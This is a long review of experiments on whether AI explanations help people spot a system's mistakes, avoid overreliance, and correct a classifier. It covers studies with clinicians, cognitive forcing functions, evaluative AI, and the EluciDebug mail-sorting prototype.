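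The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its preferred answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to discount its advice. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions. If so, explanations mislead people most when the AI's mistakes are hard to spot.

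The adaptive version was meant to reduce overreliance, and it partly did, as people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. Their accuracy still didn't improve. One possible reason is that the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so someone who only became more sceptical could easily reject as many correct answers as wrong ones. To benefit, people needed help telling which answers were wrong.

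Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on the beer task and 32% on the book task said the highlights let them read the reviews faster. Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy but not speed, so their results would not show any time saved.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased AI

The participants in that experiment were online workers whose only stake was a bonus, and experts might use explanations better. American regulators have assumed something like this in their guidance on medical AI, which asks developers to let clinicians review a system's logic for themselves.

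In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also received heatmap explanations, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

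Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a biased model trained to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heatmap should have been able to see the bias, and had good reason to reject the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps may have slightly reduced the harm from the biased model, but the estimated difference of 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2) could be due to chance. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians using the biased model with heatmaps would be several points less accurate than without AI.

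Explanations neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt people's ability to catch errors in this experiment, whereas they made it worse in the beer-review experiment. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues also found no clear change in how often people overrode bad advice. The claim that explanations make people accept wrong answers therefore holds in some experiments and not in others. Explanations in these experiments did not reliably help people catch the AI's mistakes, which is the main reason to have a person review its decisions.

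Jabbour told the university's news service that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but the viewer has to work out why. Colour over a patient's bones could mean that the model had used age as a shortcut, or a viewer could take it for a slightly blurred picture of the right area.

Smaller studies of experts had similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions behind the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In a study of professional fraud analysts, described on AIhub, LIME and two other popular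 explanation techniques brought no improvement over the baseline.

### When the explanation is the whole model

These results might be due to flaws in the explanations. LIME and heatmaps only approximate what a neural network does, so people might make better decisions if they could read the model itself. Some models are simple enough for this. For example, a doctor can add up a points score by hand and see exactly how it reaches a result. Such a model is its own explanation, one that is perfectly sound and complete in the terms used earlier.

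Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, compared decisions people made with a black-box model and with models they could read. They accounted for what people believed before seeing the model, and worked out how much reliance on the model was reasonable given the information available. People relied on the readable models more than was reasonable. The researchers concluded that making a model transparent is not enough to produce appropriate reliance, and at present hinders it.

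How much people over-relied also varied between models that experts would call equally readable. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model in two forms. The same could be done with Alice's mail sorter. It might file a message under sports if the message mentions "hockey" and "pool", or "hockey" and "tickets". A designer could present that as a rule, in those words, or as a score, with two points for "hockey", one each for "pool" and "tickets", and three points needed for sports. Both versions would sort every message the same way.

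People still relied more on the score than on the rule, and made more costly errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole numbers in the score with awkward decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rule. The extra effort of reading the decimals seems to have made them more careful. Both versions were accurate and complete, so the difference must come from how people read the display, and a developer cannot fix that by making explanations more accurate.

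### Better together than apart?

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The average effect size was 0.64 compared with unaided people, and −0.23 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. If explanations helped people catch an AI's mistakes, the combination should usually outperform either one alone.

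The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One experiment used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the advice.

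Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both and instead study how to divide the work. This recommendation goes further than their evidence supports, because they compared experiments that used explanations with other experiments that did not, and the two sets also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Haag's method is a better test of explanations because it compares groups within the same experiment, but it leads to much the same conclusion.

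Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, interpret the same 74 papers more hopefully. They point out that the typical experiment gave people a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. People in that position can't learn when the AI tends to fail, however good its explanations are. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people were given the correct answers as they went along.

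Berger and colleagues separated the conditions with feedback from those without it. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

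The evidence for this is thin, although it makes psychological sense. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies that may differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to their analysis, and the direction of the results didn't change. They say that only a direct experiment could show cause and effect.

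When a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, the explanation has not necessarily helped. In Bansal and colleagues' three tasks, which are among the largest sources of the feedback results, participants received feedback on every question. They outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they did just as well with only a confidence score. Another feedback study asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. According to Haag, who included it in his own analysis, the AI's predictions made people more accurate, and explanations added no significant improvement. Feedback may well teach people when to rely on an AI, but the experiments that provided it have not so far shown that explanations help people learn this.

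### Why guesses and ratings mislead

Explanations have a better reputation than these results support, partly because many researchers tested something other than decisions. Some asked people to guess the AI's output from its explanation, and others asked how much people liked, trusted or understood the explanation. Both methods are quicker than a realistic decision task.

The food experiments show how such substitutes can mislead designers. Among people who guessed the AI's output, 62% preferred to work with the version that showed similar plates, but among people who made the decisions themselves, 63% preferred the version that listed ingredients. A company that followed the second group's preference would have chosen the design with which people missed more of the AI's errors.

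If Buçinca and colleagues are right that people study an explanation closely only when the task forces them to, guessing tests measure what an explanation can convey to someone who studies it, but give little evidence about whether people will study it at work.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while they made the real decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the guessing task but not in the decision task. The researchers believe that talking about the explanations made the participants think harder about them. Eleven people are too few to establish that, but the finding is a useful warning that thinking aloud may change the results, since design teams commonly test products this way.

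A persuasive explanation can also raise ratings without being true. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it. Bansal and colleagues found that 53% of people on the beer task considered the adaptive explanations useful when a human had chosen the highlights, compared with 38% when LIME had. The human-chosen highlights did not make people significantly more accurate.

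The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticises researchers for testing explanations against every general-purpose criterion they can think of, with no particular task in mind. Testing whether explanations help people predict a system's behaviour still makes sense for someone supervising an agent, who has to anticipate what it will do next. But a good score on such a test isn't evidence that people will make better decisions.

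### What the experiments leave out

Haag's estimate of 0.09 applies only to people's accuracy on classification tasks. He notes that his pool of studies does not cover rankings or estimates on a continuous scale. He did not count time saved, effort, or what people learned for later, and he excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task.

More importantly for anyone directing an AI, the people in these experiments could only accept or reject the AI's advice. They could not tell it that it had misunderstood, change how it weighed a word, or stop it halfway. An explanation that doesn't improve a yes-or-no decision might still show someone which part of a system to fix, as the mail sorter's full list of words does for Alice.

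The wider collection assembled by Vaccaro and colleagues includes some open-ended tasks, such as writing text or making images. Combinations of people and AI did better on these open-ended tasks than on decision tasks, but only about a tenth of the results come from them. Berger and colleagues also recorded how much each AI system did without being told. In 368 of the 370 results, the system offered one or more suggestions and waited for the person to choose. In the other two, it went ahead unless the person stopped it.

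## When do people check an explanation instead of accepting it?

An explanation can help someone catch an AI's mistake only if they compare it with the task in front of them. Researchers have two main accounts of why people often don't. In one, people take the explanation as a sign that the system is competent and never read it closely. In the other, they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit and decide not to check. Designers would have to interrupt people who are reassured by the mere presence of an explanation, but make checking easier for people who are saving effort.

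### Explanations with no information in them

The first account draws on an experiment at a library copying machine, where researchers asked 120 people to let them go first. When the researchers had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the reason was "because I'm in a rush". But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using the machine.

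In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested such empty reasons in software. They call them "placebic", after the placebo in a drug trial. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, although she liked salad least and hoped to avoid it if that didn't affect the result too much.

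One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebic explanations, which are worded like reasons but give no useful information, such as that the app needed the user's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group was told that the app used the user's age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs, and was shown the app's confidence in each recommendation.

| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
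|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. The salad choices are also hard to interpret, because the placebic text included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and that promise may have persuaded people more than the empty reason attached to it. Three people in the placebic group rejected the salad because they found the information insufficient, so at least some of the group had read it critically.

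Other experiments suggest that people notice what an explanation contains. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-classification experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

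A weaker version of the first account fits all three results. People glance at explanations, form a general impression of how good the system is, and apply that impression to every answer. A plausible explanation improves the impression and an absurd one damages it, but neither helps people identify wrong answers.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports this comparison for written explanations, but its judges were two language models, so it doesn't show how people would have done. The models were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 45.8% with a placebic one and 47.9% with a real one, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

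### What a check costs and what it is worth

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that over-reliance is a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it, and accepting takes almost no effort. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task, so it is not surprising that these explanations failed to reduce over-reliance. For example, someone who can't guess the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of its ingredients, because they then have to guess the calories in each one and add them up.

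To vary the effort, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Five experiments with a total of 731 people tested the theory:

- In the first, people without explanations over-relied more on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in hard ones.
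- In the second, some people got the route in words ("left, up, right"). They over-relied more than people who saw it highlighted, and about as much as people with no explanation.
- The third used hard mazes and made errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
- In the fourth, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
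- The fifth measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

The written routes did not increase over-reliance, which is evidence against the first account, that the presence of an explanation is enough to win people over. The blue line's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because the sample was small and partly because a program has to detect the wall before it can change the colour. A program that can detect the wall could simply reject the answer.

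Suppose Alice has an AI assistant that answers questions about her project's files. It is wrong 10% of the time, each error wastes 10 minutes of her time, and checking catches 80% of errors. Before subtracting the time it takes, a check saves her an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds. If she has to search the files herself, which takes two minutes, she loses an average of 72 seconds per check and is better off accepting the answer. If the explanation quotes the relevant passage and she can check it in 30 seconds, she gains an average of 18 seconds per check.

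The same calculation shows why people may check less as systems improve. If the assistant were wrong only 2% of the time, a check would be worth less than 10 seconds of her time, so even the 30-second check would take too long.

It also shows how the two accounts could both be right. Alice has to guess the assistant's true error rate. If a fluent explanation makes her think the assistant is wrong only 5% of the time, she will expect a check to save 24 seconds on average and will skip one that takes 30, even though at the true rate it would save more time than it takes.

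This calculation also includes only the user's own time. When a doctor or a loan officer skips a check, an error may harm someone else, so a choice that saves the user effort can still be a bad one.

Colleagues may also influence whether people check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who copy one another's habits. In the simulation's most error-prone settings, the effort of checking strongly affected over-reliance. However, when the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, reducing that effort did not reduce the resulting losses, whereas making other people's checking highly visible led nearly everyone to check. Nobody has yet fitted this model to data from real workplaces.

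### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

If Alice sensibly skips a two-minute check and the AI's answer turns out to be wrong, she has over-relied by the usual definition, because she followed the AI when it was wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this judges her by an outcome she couldn't have known. They imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by the usual definition following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would instead call it appropriate to follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person would.

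Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A route through a maze is the ideal case, because it is slow to find and quick to check. They compare it to what computer scientists call NP-complete problems. For example, it can take an enormous amount of work to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring one connection at a time.

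Even a maze route can prove only that there is a way out. If the route goes through a wall, a different route may still work. And if the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a route to one of them doesn't show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

This explains why the same format can succeed in one task and fail in another. If an AI answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" and highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may say the film was terrible.

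Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. Two of the remaining three came from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants did just as well with only a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, whereas a stronger test would classify them beforehand.

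One kind of evidence against the argument is that an explanation can expose a wrong answer even if it can't verify a right one. If software diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that explanations improved decisions this way in a few experiments where the errors were obvious. They think it seldom works, because an AI can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one. A study by Jabbour and colleagues supports them. Clinicians who saw irrelevant heatmaps from a biased X-ray model were not clearly better at resisting its advice.

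The second is the medium maze, where people could verify the highlighted route but over-relied on the AI as much as people who weren't shown the route. So a verifiable explanation isn't always enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that it also has to save enough effort for people to bother using it. Fok and Weld partly allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree and of effort.

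With many decisions, people have nothing to verify. For example, no explanation can prove that a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened. In other cases, the proof exists outside the AI's explanation. In an experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations of sources were associated with less over-reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and argues that raising the score requires outside information suited to the subject.

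### Making people think first

A designer who can't make checking easier can make accepting harder instead. Doctors and pilots already use cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists or compulsory pauses, to interrupt quick judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three with an AI adviser. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them revise their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

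The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, that fell to 48%, and the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% that people scored on the same questions without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

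Overall, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. Forcing made people more sceptical of the AI without making them much better at recognising when it was wrong.

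People also found the forcing designs more complex. They liked them slightly less on average (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the earlier food experiments, ratings were a poor guide to performance. The people who most liked and trusted the system they used tended to catch fewer of its errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy demanding thinking, which they measured with the Need for Cognition questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, high scorers correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. Low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%).

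Recent experiments with language models have had similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a test of three milder interventions on 400 people, who answered law-school logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. One was a permanent warning about relying on the AI, another highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, and the third implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in some cases, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

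The effect of an interruption seems to depend on what people have to do during it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After a first look, one group had to pick a step and identify the assumption behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

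The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to people's cognitive load. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet people considered the what-if question more helpful. The assumptions question may have worked better because people can check a hidden assumption against the brief, whereas they might imagine a different plan without addressing the flaw in this one.

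### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and that cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's advice.

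Miller also criticises the contrastive explanations that his own survey had encouraged. An answer to "why this instead of that?" gives reasons for choosing the recommendation over an alternative, but no reasons why the alternative might be right. He proposes "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any of them.

He illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three but doesn't recommend one, so the doctor can't simply accept its answer. She chooses which diagnosis to examine. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma.

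Miller intends his approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

In an early test, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people evidence for and against each possibility made them more accurate and less reliant on the AI than giving them a recommendation did. It also slightly increased under-reliance.

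Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against applying several laws. Each person with AI help saw two illegal posts, and the AI was right about one and wrong about the other.

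| | Recommendation and rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain when the AI was wrong is the largest from any remedy in this section, even though the wrong law still had the stronger arguments. The gain was greatest when the AI's wrong choice was close to the correct law, and much smaller when that choice was irrelevant and easier to spot. However, the reasons people wrote for their reports were no better. The other laws often had only thin or placeholder arguments, so the experiment didn't test a fully balanced display.

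Whether the arguments improve overall accuracy depends on how often the AI errs. If the percentages above held elsewhere, the arguments would raise accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong and lower it by 4.7 points when it was right, so overall accuracy would improve only if the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time. The 4.7-point loss could be due to chance, in which case the threshold would be lower. In the experiment, the AI was wrong half the time.

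In Miller's own next test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with further help, while others explored the evidence with no recommendation. All the groups were about equally accurate, but exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per question, compared with 28.9 for the recommendation alone.

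The difference was in the kind of mistakes people made. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two cases apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before saying yes (the criterion). Sensitivity is *Z(H) − Z(F)* and the criterion is *−½[Z(H) + Z(F)]*, where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones they accept, and *Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve.

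Suppose one person accepts 80% of real themes and 10% of false ones, while another accepts 90% and 20%. With equal numbers of real and false themes, both are right 85% of the time and both have a sensitivity of 2.12. But the second person has a lower criterion (−0.22 versus 0.22), and so accepts twice as many false themes.

Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw a recommendation lowered their criterion by 0.19, and those who also saw an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not change the criterion significantly. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no more stable.

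Benk and Miller treat the lower criterion as a hidden bias, which is reasonable for a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person. But people in this experiment were reluctant to say yes to begin with, and a lower criterion might be an improvement in a screening programme, where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

Researchers are still working out how to build such systems. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using formal models of argument, so that several AI models could debate the options and a person could challenge each step. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest saving the slower design for cases where the AI's confidence is low or the user disagrees with it. That would limit the extra time, but it depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations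 also relied on the AI's confidence, and they did not make people more accurate.

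## Do explanations help people correct a system that has learned the wrong thing?

When Alice finds Bob's message about the project review in her sports folder, the obvious fix is to drag it into the project folder. That gives the sorter one more labelled example, but no information about which part of the message mattered. The sorter will now treat every word in it, including "hockey", as slightly better evidence for the project folder, so a later message about the hockey pool may end up there. More examples would eventually correct this, but Kulesza and colleagues point out that the hockey season may be over before Alice has enough mail from Bob.

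They proposed a more direct method, explanatory debugging. The system shows the reasons for its prediction, the user edits those reasons, and the edit changes the model. Alice would see that "hockey" had outweighed "review", open the full list of words, and drag up the bar for "review" in project mail. Suppose this makes "review" ten times as likely in project mail as in sports mail, instead of four times. The odds in favour of sports then fall from 2:1 (8 × 1/4) to 4:5 (8 × 1/10), and Bob's message moves to the project folder.

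### Seven principles

Three of the principles behind explanatory debugging concern the system's explanation, and four concern the user's correction. EluciDebug, the prototype, applies them as follows.

| Principle | What EluciDebug does |
|---|---|
| Be sound | Shows both things that affect a prediction: the words in the message and the size of each folder |
| Be complete | Lists every word the classifier can use |
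| Don't overwhelm | Starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Lets people add, remove and reweight words in the list itself |
| Be reversible | Has an undo button with no limit on the number of steps |
| Always honour feedback | Recalculates predictions after every edit, and keeps the edit in force as more mail arrives |
| Show small changes | Marks each rise or fall in confidence with an arrow, and shades messages whose predicted folder has just changed |

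The principles about correction are mostly based on what makes people give up. People ignore explanations when they can't see the benefit of reading them, so they should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself. They may also be afraid of making the system worse, and an undo button lets them experiment. In an earlier study of thermostats that learn from their owners, people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect. A correction's effect may also be too small to move any message to another folder, in which case the arrows are the only sign that it worked.

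An explanation of a classifier that uses thousands of words must be either very long or incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues therefore simplified the model instead of the explanation, restricting it to the ten words that best separated the folders until the user added more. In their tests, increasing the number of words from 10 to 50 did not improve accuracy. However, the restriction had a drawback when people labelled a lot of mail.

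### What an edit does to the arithmetic

EluciDebug estimates how likely a word is in a given folder with this formula:

*P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)*

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled mail, and *p* is a small number, usually 1, that the classifier adds to the count. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Without *p*, a word that had never occurred in a folder would have a probability of zero there, and because the classifier multiplies probabilities, that one word would rule out the folder. EluciDebug also lets the user raise *p*, which has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to the folder.

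Suppose the classifier sorts mail about hockey and baseball using ten words, each with *p* = 1, and has counted 90 occurrences of these words in each folder. One of the words, "playoff", has occurred once in each. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 90), or 2/100, in both folders, so it doesn't affect the result. A user who thinks it is a hockey word raises its *p* in the hockey folder to 11. Its probability there becomes (11 + 1) / (20 + 90), or 12/110, which is about 5.5 times the baseball figure. If the folders are the same size, the classifier's estimate that a message containing only that word is about hockey rises from 50% to about 85%.

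As a side effect, the edit makes each of the other nine words about 9% less likely in hockey mail, because the bottom of the fraction has grown from 100 to 110.

If *p* stayed fixed, the correction would fade as the folder grew. If the hockey folder grew tenfold with the same mix of words, "playoff" would have 10 real occurrences out of 900, and its probability would fall from 10.9% to (11 + 10) / (20 + 900), or 2.3%. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing *p* in proportion to the counts. The word's *p* becomes 110, the sum of *p* becomes 200, and the probability is 120/1100, the same as before. But this rule also preserves mistakes, so if the user was wrong about "playoff", the sorter will keep exaggerating the word by the same factor until somebody notices.

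Users can also make only the corrections that the model can represent. Alice can make "hockey" count for less in all her mail, but she can't limit the change to messages about scheduling conflicts.

### Thirty minutes with hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with five labelled messages about hockey and five about baseball, and participants could label another 1,185. They had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty participants had explanations and could edit words as well as label messages, while the other 37 had no explanations and could only label messages.

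The researchers measured the result with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. For example, if 90% of the messages a classifier labels as hockey are about hockey, and it finds 80% of all hockey messages, its F1 is about 0.85.

| Average per person | Labels only | Explanations and word edits |
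|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or reweighted | 0 | 61 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, recalculated with all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Explanatory debugging was more efficient and led to higher final accuracy with the classifier people were actually using. Those who used it also rated their version more helpful (4.8 out of 6, against 4.3), and the NASA-TLX questionnaire showed no detectable difference in workload.

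The result reversed when the researchers recalculated the scores with a classifier that used every word in the labelled messages. People who had only labelled messages reached 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the other group. The recalculation ignored the word edits, so it compares 182 labels with 47. It shows that a large number of labels is very valuable to a classifier that can use every word in the messages. Nobody measured how such a classifier would perform with both labels and word edits.

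Gain per action also slightly overstates the benefit of word edits, because labelling is quicker. In the same half hour, the labelling group made about 182 changes and the editing group about 108. Someone with a thousand messages and time to label them may do better with labels, but Alice has only a few messages from Bob, so she needs each correction to have a large effect. The overview *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) states that a handful of explanations is often worth many labels. The gain in EluciDebug was smaller, with an action by someone with explanations worth about two by someone without them.

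The editing tools may have discouraged people from labelling. Three people in the editing group labelled no messages, whereas everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

The mental-model scores were 52% higher with explanations, but they partly measure whether people could read the explanation, as well as what they had learned from it. About three-quarters of the difference came from "subtle" words, which have no obvious link to a topic but happened to occur in the training messages. The editing group scored 6.8 out of 8 on these and the labelling group 2.8, but only the editing group had a list of important words, like the one in the prototype, during the test. The list did not show the effect of folder size, and on that the editing group averaged only 1.8 out of 8. Most people in both groups got none of the folder-size questions right, although the "Why" display had explained folder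 size in every message.

People may learn how a system reasons by giving feedback on its explanations. In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019), people who could give feedback on a recommender's explanations became better at recognising its correct reasoning, while people who used it repeatedly without giving feedback did not significantly improve.

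### Was it the explanation or the chance to reply?

In the EluciDebug experiment, one group could see the classifier's reasons and edit the words it used, while the other could do neither. The experiment therefore can't show whether the explanations helped or whether people would have done just as well with an empty box for typing useful words.

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback independently. They used the same kind of classifier and the same two sports, and asked 180 people to imagine sorting their boss's email. Each person reviewed 20 predictions, five of them wrong. Half of the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could correct or confirm the label, and a third could suggest three important words.

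After the study, the researchers applied everyone's feedback to the model, which had started at 76.5% accuracy. Labels raised accuracy to 83.6% on average, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Showing people explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. In a second experiment, with another 180 people and a model that was already 94.4% accurate, the gains were much smaller, and explanations again made almost no difference.

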